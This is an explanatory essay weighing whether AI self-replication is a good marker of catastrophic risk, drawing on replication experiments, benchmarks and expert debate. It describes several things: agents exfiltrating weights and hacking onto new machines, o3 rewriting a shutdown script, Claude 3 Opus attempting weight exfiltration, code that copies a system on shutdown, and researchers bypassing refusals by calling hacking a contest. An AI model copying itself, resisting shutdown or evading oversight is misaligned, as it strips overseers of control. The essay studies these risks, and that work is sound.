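# The sceptical case against AI self-replication as a marker of catastrophic risk

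## What AI self-replication is and how it became a warning sign

AI self-replication occurs when an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The systems in question are built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Other software can turn that text into actions on a computer. Since about 2023, researchers, companies and governments have listed the ability to self-replicate among the signs that an AI system has become dangerous. Sceptics argue that it is a poor sign because copies are expensive to run, easy to cut off and only loosely connected with large-scale harm.

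On 12 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that small models may be months away from copying themselves onto poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. People still dispute how alarming this is, and the answer depends largely on what they mean by copying.

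### What has to be copied

A trained language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Copying the model means copying this file. The file does nothing until a machine runs inference, which means loading the weights into memory and calculating a reply one small piece of text at a time. An ordinary processor runs a large model too slowly to be of much use, so operators rely on accelerators, chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others, including the makers of GPT and Claude, keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet.

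A running model only emits text. Software called the harness turns this text into action. It gives the model a task, reads the reply, carries out any commands in it, returns the result to the model and repeats. Self-replication depends on this loop because, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a language model cannot normally read its own weights. An agent (a model together with its harness) can copy itself only when it can issue commands on a machine where its weights are stored as a file, and the operating system does the copying. The copies are exact, so natural selection has no variation to work on and, as Hintze notes, a model that spreads this way multiplies without evolving. The comparison with living things is misleading in this respect.

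Several things must reach the new machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, the software that runs inference, and the harness. If the copy was to make further copies, the agent also had to pass along the prompt that gave the original its task. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a live copy as two running programs, a server that runs the model and an agent program that accepts tasks and issues commands. Some of the Fudan trials failed because one of these was missing. A system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 did not recognise that it had to start a model process, and either struggled with a copy that never answered or launched a dummy server in the model's place. In another trial, the system suspected that two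 programs were competing for the same network port and killed the server running its own model.

A system whose weights stay on a company's servers can copy its harness but not its model. The original and the copy both call the same remote model, so both stop when the company switches it off. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) therefore tested mainly open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They also don't count an agent that installs a different model as self-replicating, because they are concerned with copies that could copy themselves in turn. By that rule, some published results measure a related skill rather than self-replication. For example, Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, but the agents installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because they had no access to their own weights.

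### From a copied file to a growing population

The word "self-replication" is used for achievements of very different difficulty. The easiest is copying the file that contains the model's weights. With an open-weight model, any computer user can do this, and so can a short script with no intelligence.

Starting a working copy is harder. Pan and colleagues divide the job into gaining access to the target device, transferring the code and weights, installing any missing software and launching the model, and finally launching the agent program. A trial succeeds when the model and the agent program both run and respond to queries. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, uses a similar definition but requires the copy to be on other machines or clusters. The Fudan group's 2024 trials did not always meet that condition. After a first experiment with two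 connected computers, Pan and colleagues switched to a single isolated device for safety and asked the system to start a new running instance there. The stricter definition makes more sense for assessing risk, since a copy on the same computer stops running when that computer is shut down.

The copy then has to stay running. The machine's owner pays for its electricity and may notice that an expensive chip is doing work nobody requested. If the agent rented the machine, it will have to pay the bill. A test that ends when the copy first answers a query doesn't measure whether the copy can stay running.

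A population of copies grows only if its reproduction number, the average number of new working copies that one copy makes before it is removed, is above one. Suppose that a copy makes *b* new working copies a day on average, and that a fraction *d* of the existing copies goes offline for good each day. A copy then lasts 1/*d* days on average, and the reproduction number is *R* = *b*/*d*. If *R* is below one, the population dies out, but it can do some damage first. A hundred copies with *R* = 0.9 make 90 more, which make 81 more, and so on, for a total of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 copies. If *R* is above one, the population doubles every ln 2/(*b* − *d*) days for as long as suitable machines remain. With *b* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, *R* is 3 and the population doubles about every three and a half days, growing a thousandfold in five weeks. These figures are invented for illustration. Tom's Guide's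 *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic as expecting a "doubling time of days" for a replicator on household devices, which Anthropic considers slow.

Self-sustaining replication is the name for the case where the copies obtain their own computing power, stay running and make further copies. The most systematic attempt to break it into parts is UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published in 2025. It rests on four capabilities:

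- **Obtaining model weights.** The agent must extract its own weights from a controlled environment. One task asks it to move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength, such as encryption.
- **Replicating onto compute.** The agent must deploy itself on new systems. In the most demanding version it sets up copies across a network of machines, and the test checks whether a copy can then do the same.
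- **Obtaining resources.** The agent must acquire money or computing power, for example by opening an account with a cloud provider, or by forging a selfie and an identity document good enough to fool a simple customer check.
- **Persistence.** The agent must keep its access to the new machines and avoid coming back under human control for extended periods.

The following match between capabilities and stages is only approximate, because an agent may need money to start a copy and will need it again to keep that copy running.

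| Stage | What it takes | RepliBench capabilities involved |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Access to the weights and space to store them | Obtaining weights |
| Starting a working copy | A suitable machine, a running model, a running harness | Replicating onto compute; obtaining resources if the agent must rent the machine |
| Keeping it running | Continued access and some way to cover or hide the cost | Persistence; obtaining resources |
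| Sustaining a growing population | A reproduction number above one | All four, performed by the copies |

Most published demonstrations of "self-replication" belong in the second row. Air and colleagues count a run as successful when the copy answers inference requests, whether or not it can make another copy. They treat a chain of copies as a separate, stricter criterion. A headline about self-replication may refer to any of the four rows, and a reader who mistakes a second-row result for a fourth-row one will greatly overestimate the danger.

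All of this concerns a system's ability to copy itself. Tests of ability usually set aside, on purpose, the question of whether it would try to do so without being told to. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of the subject, and it went further. When a model declined a task, human overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let the model carry on. The study also did much to turn self-replication into a warning sign.

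### How copying became a red line

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, but Pan and colleagues observe that the technology was then too immature to raise safety concerns. They date the concern to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a statement with many well-known signatories that mentions self-replication together with self-improvement.

Kinniment and her co-authors, at the evaluation group now called METR, made the concern testable by proposing a threshold, "autonomous replication and adaptation", for a system that can make money, use it to obtain more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. They did not require the system to be able to steal its own weights, because they wanted the threshold to apply even if someone had already leaked them. They chose these skills because a system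 that has them is harder to assess. Once it can multiply outside human control, they argue, an evaluator must consider what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which makes it much harder to put an upper bound on the risk. The term has since loosened. Tom's Guide describes its meaning in Anthropic's 2026 report as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control, and does not mention earning money.

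In October 2023 the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in England, called for red lines. Any AI system that crossed one would have to be terminated immediately, "including all copies", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, drew a red line at self-replication. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported at the time that 24 experts signed the resulting statement, which is not binding.

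IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five red lines, the first of which is "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". It bars any AI system from being able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both "exact copies of itself" and the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

The red line on copying forbids an ability, so a system that could copy itself but never did would already have crossed it. The wording also refers to approval and assistance together. In the Fudan trials, the researchers told the system to replicate and then left it alone, so it had approval of a sort but no assistance. On a strict reading, which the paper's title follows, copying requires both, so the system crossed the line. If the line bans only unauthorised copying, it did not apply to these trials.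 The red line on copying also sets no level of harm, whereas the one on cyberattacks applies to attacks that a system can execute autonomously and that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The statement does not explain why copying belongs on the list, but it does ask for methods to make the red lines testable before any system is likely to cross them.

Governments took up similar language. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives autonomous replication and adaptation as an example of how an AI might evade human oversight. Later that year the scientists' dialogue (IDAIS) met again, in Venice. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers should have to show domestic authorities that their systems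 will not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies had written replication into their own safety frameworks, though some have since given it less weight.

### Marker and cause

A marker is an observable ability whose appearance people take as evidence that catastrophic risk has risen, whether or not the ability causes the harm. A high reading on an upstream river gauge is a marker of flooding in the town below, whereas a breach in the town's flood wall is a cause. Repairing the wall keeps water out, but tampering with the gauge only removes the warning. If copying is a cause of catastrophe, preventing it makes the world safer. But if it is only a marker of some more general competence, training a model to refuse to copy itself could hide the sign without reducing the competence.

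The literature often conflates the claim that self-replication would help cause a catastrophe with the claim that it is evidence of danger. Pan and colleagues make both kinds of claim in one sentence of their abstract, calling self-replication an "essential step" for AI to outsmart human beings and an "early signal" for rogue AIs. Either could be true without the other. Their later study offers some support for the second. Among the 32 systems tested, they saw self-replication only in those whose model scored above 39 on average on LiveBench, a test of general ability. So the skill does track general competence, but for that reason someone who already knows a model's general scores may learn rather little from a replication test.

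Bayes' rule shows how much a marker should change an estimate of risk. It multiplies the prior odds of an event by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the marker if the event is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If the ability to self-replicate would appear in 90% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and 10% of those that do not, the ratio is 9 and seeing the ability should raise the estimate to about 32%. If it would instead appear in 80% of the safe worlds, perhaps because every competent coding agent can install software on a server, the ratio is 1.125 and the estimate should rise to about 5.6%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is in effect about how likely the ability is to appear in safe worlds.

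According to UK AISI, a model that cannot do all the component tasks in its tests probably cannot replicate autonomously, but a model that can do them all might still be unable to. The institute says the consequences of autonomous replication could range from a minor annoyance, such as a particularly stubborn spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. Even the cyberattacks would fall well short of catastrophe, so it is unclear whether passing a replication test means that catastrophe is closer, or by how much.

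## The case for treating self-replication as a marker

People who take a positive replication test as a serious warning usually start with whether humans could shut the system down. The most capable models run on their makers' servers, so their makers can shut them down. Jeffrey Ladish agrees in *All Compute Is Food*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He directs Palisade Research, the Berkeley group that ran the experiments by Air and colleagues. In earlier Palisade tests, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Ladish says nobody risked losing control of it, because a user could disable access to the model and OpenAI could shut it down in the data centre. He worries about systems that could not be stopped in either way.

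Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To switch an AI system off, people have to know which machines it runs on and be able to reach them.
2. A self-sustaining population takes that away, because copies keep appearing on machines nobody has identified.
3. Once the ability exists, someone or something will start such a population.
4. People may never be able to get rid of an established population.
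5. Evaluators can detect the ability before any system has used it to do harm.
6. A positive test is therefore an early warning, and it comes while there is still time to act.

It is close to a truism that people must find a machine before they can switch it off. The other premises are factual claims, and any of them could be false. The premise that someone or something will start a population of copies is easy to overlook, because most testers tell the system to copy itself and so supply the missing motive.

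### Losing the off switch

In the interview, Ladish responds to a question that the comedian Jon Stewart had asked another guest: how dangerous can a thing be if unplugging its brain kills it? Ladish calls the question fair, but answers that if a system is better than any human at hacking, nobody knows where its brain is, or it is on a million computers at once. Stopping it might then mean shutting down the internet, which he considers terrifying but perhaps feasible. He made a blunter claim to The Guardian, which is harder to defend. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes him as saying that the world is fast approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

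Min points out in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that once copies exist, shutting down one infected computer is not enough. Responders have to push the reproduction number below one. Figures from Air and colleagues suggest this could be hard. Each replication in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 industry report that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. A copy that made another every hour for ten days would produce 240 more.

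That sum assumes an endless supply of easy targets. The experimenters gave each agent the address of the next vulnerable machine, and they think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main bottleneck. Ladish also concedes that most computers a hacker might break into at random have no chip that could run a capable model, which he calls a significant limitation. He describes finding the few million useful machines among billions as a search problem, and suggests that an AI system could solve it by targeting software developers who already have access to the right hardware. How quickly copies would spread depends on how many suitable machines there are, how fast defenders find the copies, and how willing cloud and payment firms are to cut them off. All of these can be measured, or at least estimated from the history of computer worms.

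Ladish doesn't think the population has to be large. AI companies rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, to catch it planning something harmful. Copies on stolen machines would escape this monitoring. He suggests that a few thousand of them might be enough to work out a plan for breaking into one of the AI companies, which have much of the world's computing power. Kinniment and colleagues have a less dramatic concern, that a large population could do serious harm with crude methods such as ransomware, blackmail or paying people to commit crimes.

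Even on Ladish's account, copying is only part of what a takeover would require. AI systems would also have to manage the whole physical supply chain behind their chips, from mines to factories, or get people to manage it for them. He expects that as long as humans remain better at strategy, they will be able to defend well-secured infrastructure with their own AI agents, and that AI worms will mostly take over poorly secured machines. His warning about shutdown is therefore mainly about systems more capable than today's.

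### Segerie and selection among copies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Center for AI Safety in Paris, argued in 2024 that a population of AI copies could become permanent. If renting a GPU costs a dollar an hour, a copy that reliably earns more than that can pay for itself and spend the surplus on more copies. He expected the population to grow exponentially and then level off, persisting somewhat like an endemic virus.

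Segerie thought that eradicating a self-replicating AI would cost too much. People would already have shared the model's weights over peer-to-peer networks. Restarting every cloud provider's machines would not be enough, because a copy could lie dormant on someone's own computer and a single survivor could begin the spread again. He pointed out that shutting down the internet would disrupt the supply of food to cities. He gave a 60% probability that a system able to adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

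Selection would be partly responsible for the loss of control. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that copies which evade detection, earn money efficiently or resist interference will displace those that do not. The population would drift towards whatever helps it survive and spread, whether or not its makers wanted that. Segerie had stressed in 2024 that selection would act on goals as well as skills. His example was an evolution simulation in which digital organisms learned to play dead to avoid being eliminated.

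Hintze's point that exact copies do not evolve doesn't defeat this argument, because Segerie assumes that the copies alter themselves, for example by retraining slightly so that a scan for the original file no longer detects them. But a system could pass a replication test without being able to do this. Variation could also arise outside the weights, in the prompts and notes that a copy carries. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ladish describes chatbot users who posted prompts online that recreate a particular AI persona. The personas that tried hardest to spread themselves spread the most, even though no model's weights changed. So selection among AI copies is possible, but a test of copying alone gives little evidence that it will happen.

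Segerie thought the first self-sustaining systems would probably be quite stupid, and he did not claim they would be lethal. Society might manage to stop them if they became disruptive, he thought, and they could even be useful on balance, which would encourage people to keep building them. He feared the next generation more, and he expected humans to lose control long before anyone died as a result.

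This concession helps the case for a marker, because a warning sign is useful only if it appears some time before the harm. But Segerie was unsure whether a convincing warning would come before the point of no return. He guessed in 2024 that the world had between six months and five years. The six months have passed, and in May 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist whom Landymore quotes, knew of no case outside the laboratory.

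### Who would start it

An AI system might begin copying itself on its own initiative, though the evidence that current systems are inclined to do so is mixed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Ladish thinks today's models have a strong drive to finish tasks but no consistent wish to survive. That could change as companies train models on longer tasks, since an agent that stays running gets more done.

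A second version of the argument does not depend on any of this, because people release the replicating agents on purpose. Air and colleagues, who discuss this version before rogue AI, argue that criminals and state-aligned groups already have reasons to want such a tool, including evading sanctions, gathering intelligence and keeping access to a network while its owners try to expel them. They would not need to steal a model from an AI company, since every model that copied its own weights in the Palisade experiments is free to download, as is the software around it. Safety training would not be much of an obstacle either. The Qwen models often refused to hack, but the researchers could get round the refusals by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

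Pan and colleagues showed that a bad actor might need to add very little code to make an AI system survive a shutdown. They inserted a short piece of code that responded to a shutdown signal by instructing the system to replicate before it stopped. The original shut down, but a copy kept running with the same code in its start-up script. The system did not need its own goal of surviving, because a person had written the instruction to replicate.

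Outside experts seem to find deliberate release more believable. Those interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI system running wild. Deliberate release makes it much more likely that a population of copies will get started, but catastrophe becomes a less obvious result. Criminals usually want money, and a tool that helps them steal it may only add to an existing problem. For the outcome to be far worse, the releaser would have to intend mass harm or lose control of the copies. Losing control is plausible, since the releaser would also have difficulty finding and removing them.

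### Whether the test comes early enough

Pan and colleagues call replication an early signal of rogue AI because chains of copies could grow into an uncontrolled population, take over more devices and cooperate against humans. Their 2025 paper describes its findings as a "time buffer" in which governments can agree on controls, but it is unclear how long the buffer lasts. The group reports that AI systems crossed the red line of self-replication in 2024, and no uncontrolled population is known to have followed. The signal may have come very early, or it may have been a false alarm. Without a stated lead time, the claim that replication is an early signal is hard to refute, and each further year without incident makes it look more likely that AI systems commonly gain this ability without catastrophe following.

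Tests of the separate skills are better suited to early warning than a single pass-or-fail test. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues designed 12 tasks that were easier than real replication, so that failure would be a good sign that an agent could not yet survive in the wild. They also varied the obstacles so that improvement in one skill would not raise all the scores at once. Their agents completed only the easiest tasks.

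Scores have risen since then. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the UK institute's RepliBench tests, judged in 2025 that none of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded on many of the components. According to Air and colleagues, the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that success rates increased with size in one family of Qwen models, from 0% at 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 40% at 32 billion and 100% at 72 billion. It proposes a threshold that would trigger an early warning and precautions before a model's release.

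Separate scores can also show which abilities are still missing. In September 2025, Grey and Segerie listed three: passing identity checks, setting up copies that last, and getting past realistic security. They also reported that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks lasting weeks. Air and colleagues say that the length of tasks AI agents can handle has been doubling roughly every four months. If that pace held from GPT-5's release in August 2025, agents would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about spring 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, but a marker that gives a year or two of notice would be valuable.

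But a reassuring result can be wrong. OpenAI and Google tested their own models on component tasks and reported minimal risk. The Fudan group then got models that ranked lower on public leaderboards to make complete copies of themselves, using a harness that made the model plan three steps ahead. The tests were different, so the results do not strictly conflict, but they suggest that a model's score depends a good deal on the software around it. Kinniment and colleagues had warned that their results put no upper limit on what a model could do with better software or further training. They also thought that one generation's failure gave little assurance about the next unless evaluators tested the new model during training.

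The timing of tests matters most for open-weight models. If a company finds that a model on its own servers can replicate, it can restrict or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall downloaded copies, so a test is of little use unless it comes before release. Segerie therefore wanted a non-proliferation treaty in place before models that could survive on their own became available.

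## The sceptics' objections and how they fit together

Sceptics have practical and conceptual objections to treating self-replication as a marker of catastrophic risk. The practical objections are about whether copies could spread at all with present technology, given the size of model files, the scarcity of accelerators, the need to pay for computing power, and the chance that defenders notice. Better hardware does little to weaken the conceptual objections, which are about whether harm would follow if copies did spread.

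| Objection | Family | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are too large to move unnoticed | Practical | Capable models with much smaller files |
| Too few machines have suitable accelerators | Practical | Smaller models, or better chips in ordinary devices |
| Copies cannot pay for computing power | Practical | Lax providers, human accomplices or theft |
| Defenders would find and remove the copies | Practical | Copies that hide well, or defenders who don't look |
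| Catastrophe does not require copying | Conceptual | A showing that every serious route to it passes through copying |
| Copying alone does no great harm | Conceptual | A showing that a surviving population would become very harmful |
| A model that needs scattered copies is too weak to matter | Conceptual | A showing that many weak copies add up to a strong system |

The claim about weakness is more empirical than the other six, because it depends partly on how much a shortage of computing power holds a system back.

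The practical objections dispute two premises of the argument for a marker, that copies would keep appearing on machines nobody has identified and that people might never get rid of them. The conceptual objections mostly concern a step missing from those premises. A population of copies that nobody can switch off is not in itself a catastrophe, so the argument also needs an explanation of how it would become one.

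### Why one barrier may be enough

A copy produces a successor only if several things go right in turn. It has to find a machine, get access to it, fit a working model onto it and keep that model running long enough to try again. Suppose that a copy makes *n* attempts in its lifetime, and that the steps succeed with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. The reproduction number is then *R* = *n* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ. With 1,000 attempts and four steps that each succeed 30% of the time, *R* is 8.1 and the population explodes. If one of those steps succeeds only 1% of the time and the others stay as they were, *R* is 0.27 and the population dies out. (These numbers are again invented.)

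Anyone who predicts an outbreak has to believe that every barrier will fail, so a practical sceptic needs only one barrier to hold. This gives the sceptic an advantage in the argument, though there are three reasons to think it is smaller than it looks.

A barrier stops the population only if it lies on every route. Strict checks by cloud companies would stop a copy from renting a server, but not from stealing one. Software can also try again easily, and in the example above, four times as many attempts per copy would push *R* back above one. The barriers are also not independent. A smaller model is easier to move, runs on more machines and causes less suspicious traffic, so a technical advance that shrank models could weaken three objections together. The four practical objections may therefore be largely one objection about model size.

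The conceptual objections don't depend on any of this arithmetic. Someone who thinks that copying does little harm can grant that *R* is 8.1.

### What specialists said in 2026

Security specialists who commented on the Palisade experiments in May 2026 mostly gave practical reasons for calm. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that replicating a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". He thought replication was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable, because of the resources it would need. Experts also pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Jamieson O'Reilly gave another practical reason that month when he said he knew of no case outside the laboratory, though this describes only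 the record up to that date, which a single outbreak would change.

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the Palisade agent "a worm with a planner attached". But he thought the pace was new, because the success rate of Anthropic's leading models on the full sequence of steps had risen from 6% to 81% within a year. Those agents were installing Qwen rather than copying themselves, so the figures mainly show improving hacking skill.

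In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much larger claim. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control, and that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that experts doubted this was feasible. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* gives two of their reasons. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the internet has no central switch because it runs on millions of routers from different manufacturers with different operating systems. John Thickstun of Cornell University said that AI agents would have to obtain advanced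 chips, which are in limited supply, and would need human help to get many of them.

Misra's point answers Amodei well but is weaker against those who treat replication as a marker. A population of copies can grow without taking over the whole internet if enough machines share the same weaknesses. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack would not have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster.

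In its October post, Anthropic tried to answer the objections about size and computing power. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), the company found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already perform many of the separate tasks, though they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. The models could assemble the computing power they needed from cheap internet-connected devices, and they replicated across a simplified test network.

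Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the paper interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration", and said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. His objection is conceptual. It concerns what the results imply, so he could hold it even if he accepted every result in the post. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, similarly judged the threat less novel than it seems. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took a position in between. She thought the possibility worth considering after a summer of incidents with rogue agents, but said that nobody yet knew how likely it was.

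### Ngo and life at the fringes

The AI researcher Richard Ngo combined both kinds of objection in a reply to Segerie (2024) in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. He pictured self-replicating agents at the fringes of human society, where they would constantly have to fight off attempts to detect them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool the police as well.

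Ngo agreed that a superintelligence could do all this, and that its spread would be terrible. But he thought people overrated the danger from models at roughly human level or slightly above. While the rogue copies struggled to survive, companies would be deploying millions of other models on sensitive work, including AI research, and some of those might pursue goals nobody intended. He compared rogue copies to North Korea's weapons programme during an arms race between the United States and China. The programme might cause trouble, but it would always be the smaller problem, and two powers able to end their own race could also deal with North Korea.

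This argument is persuasive largely because the copies face a trade-off between survival and power. A few inconspicuous copies may survive, but they have little power. If they multiply, they can do more work, but Ngo pointed out that they also become easier to detect and shut down. He thought it would be hard to stop them from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power.

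Several people in the discussion doubted that humans would fight autonomous AI systems as constantly as Ngo assumed. One put the chance that humanity would hunt down all such systems at only about 60%, partly because this person knew of no law forbidding them from existing. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* raises the question of whether a cloud company would have the legal right to remove one. Hjalmar Wijk argued that agents could recruit people to buy chips for them and then operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Insurgent groups and hacker networks organised this way have been very difficult to eliminate, even when governments tried hard.

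Wijk did not expect rogue agents to get hold of 5% of the world's GPUs, and he did not think the skills needed for survival were enough for a takeover or even for significant damage. He disagreed with Ngo about whether people could eradicate the copies, but granted that they could keep the population small. If both are right, the copies could persist like Segerie's endemic virus, but anyone predicting a catastrophe would still need a separate argument for it.

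Ngo's comparison with the leading companies is easier to dispute. It shows that copies would fall behind while the companies race ahead. One participant objected that this amounts to saying that rogue copies can't destroy the world if the AI companies do it first. Segerie replied that if governments paused AI development, the copies could keep improving at their own speed. Ngo thought that a world able to pause AI development could easily hold back rogue agents too. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the exchange, was less confident, and guessed that powerful AI systems in the wild might make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. Neither of them had much evidence. Segerie conceded that some of his language, such as "we are screwed" without a treaty, had been too strong, but he still thought that such agents might be very hard to stop.

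### The economic version of the argument

The debate revived in 2026 after Guan, Blanchard and colleagues published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Earlier worms such as WannaCry exploited predetermined flaws, so patching those flaws could stop them. The paper's experimental worm uses open-weight models to find a way into each machine. Derelict (2026) read the results with growing alarm in *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*. In a reply, another pseudonymous writer, vals tutor, argued that such agents were very unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

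The reply is mostly economic. Computing power that can run a leading model is extremely valuable, so its owners have good reason to guard it, to notice when it goes missing and to reset a data centre if they must. A replicator would get the machines that people neglect, which tend not to be worth much. The leading companies also have far more chips, and can defend with better models than the worms can attack with. Vals tutor forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than about 1% of the computing power used for AI inference. A participant in the 2024 discussion had added that lawful agents, run by people for profit, would compete for the same work and drive down what a rogue agent could earn. That competition would undermine Segerie's self-funding copy, though not one that steals its computing power.

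But owners do not always guard what is valuable. Vals tutor acknowledged that AI companies had set up much of their own training hardware negligently in early 2026. A commenter who works in cybersecurity estimated that at least two out of three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. This is one person's impression, drawn from clients who often call because they are already under attack, though the commenter had tried to allow for that. Derelict also noted that worms could avoid notice by working slowly and outside busy hours. Derelict answered the economic argument by saying that attackers use stolen resources while defenders have to pay for theirs, and that a worm can do a great deal of damage without keeping up with the best models, as long as it is good at breaking in, spreading and hiding.

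Derelict and vals tutor are partly arguing about different outcomes. A worm that shut down hospitals in several countries would confirm Derelict's fears without refuting vals tutor's claim that such worms do not threaten human survival. Vals tutor mainly meant models well behind the leading ones, since a leading model with strong hacking skills and bad aims might take over permanently. The argument that rogue copies are manageable also depends on AI companies investing in security and remaining free to use their best models for defence.

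### "Not dangerous" and "a poor marker"

The claim that self-replication is a poor marker of catastrophic risk is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that self-replication is not dangerous. The stronger claim is a prediction about what copies will do, and one serious outbreak would prove it wrong. A sceptic who calls self-replication a poor marker is claiming only that the result of a test should not change anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk by much. That can be true even if some self-replicating systems are very dangerous, as long as many harmless ones would pass the same test.

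People who play down the danger do not always reject the marker. Watkins considered self-replication less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords, but he called the Palisade study "a warning about where those threats are heading". Greenblatt agreed with Ngo that rogue copies were not a very compelling threat on their own, yet he thought the ability was a reasonable threshold for putting a rough limit on danger. When pressed, Segerie himself fell back on a similar argument, describing the ability as one of the last arbitrary red lines available before AI progress accelerates. That is a reason to draw a line there even if nothing terrible happens when a system crosses it.

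Ngo thought evaluators had introduced autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and that people had since mistaken it for a threat in its own right. He agreed that a system that can't replicate is probably not very dangerous, but only because replication requires relatively little skill. A decent software engineer could do most of what it takes, whereas the threats he found more plausible require hacking at expert level or beyond. A system would therefore pass the test well before it became a serious danger.

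If Ngo is right, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. In the earlier example where the ability is also common in safe worlds, a pass barely changes an estimate of 5%, but a fail lowers it to about 2.6%. A fail is only partly reassuring, though, because, as Greenblatt pointed out and Wijk accepted, a system that could not survive on its own might still do serious harm from inside the company that built it, using access the company had given it.

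## Is replication necessary or sufficient for catastrophe?

Pan and colleagues call self-replication an "essential step" for AI to outsmart human beings, which implies that no such catastrophe could happen without it. One plausible route to catastrophe without copying would be enough to refute this. Some people assume the converse, that a system able to copy itself must be dangerous, and one harmless self-replicating system would refute that. Both claims fail fairly easily, but self-replication could still be a useful marker of catastrophic risk.

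### Harm without copying

Someone who wants an AI system's help attacking a power grid needs only one working instance of a capable model, which they can rent or download. If they want a thousand instances, they can start them themselves. The harm depends on what the model can do and how good the target's defences are. Self-replication would help this person only if they wanted the attack to carry on without them.

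A system could also do harm from its developer's own computers. AI companies run very large numbers of model copies and give many of them tools. These copies already have accelerators, electricity and staff who keep everything running, and one with a harmful goal would lose most of this by moving to a stolen server. This was mainly a thought experiment until July 2026, when something similar happened, though with limited damage.

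### The attack on Hugging Face

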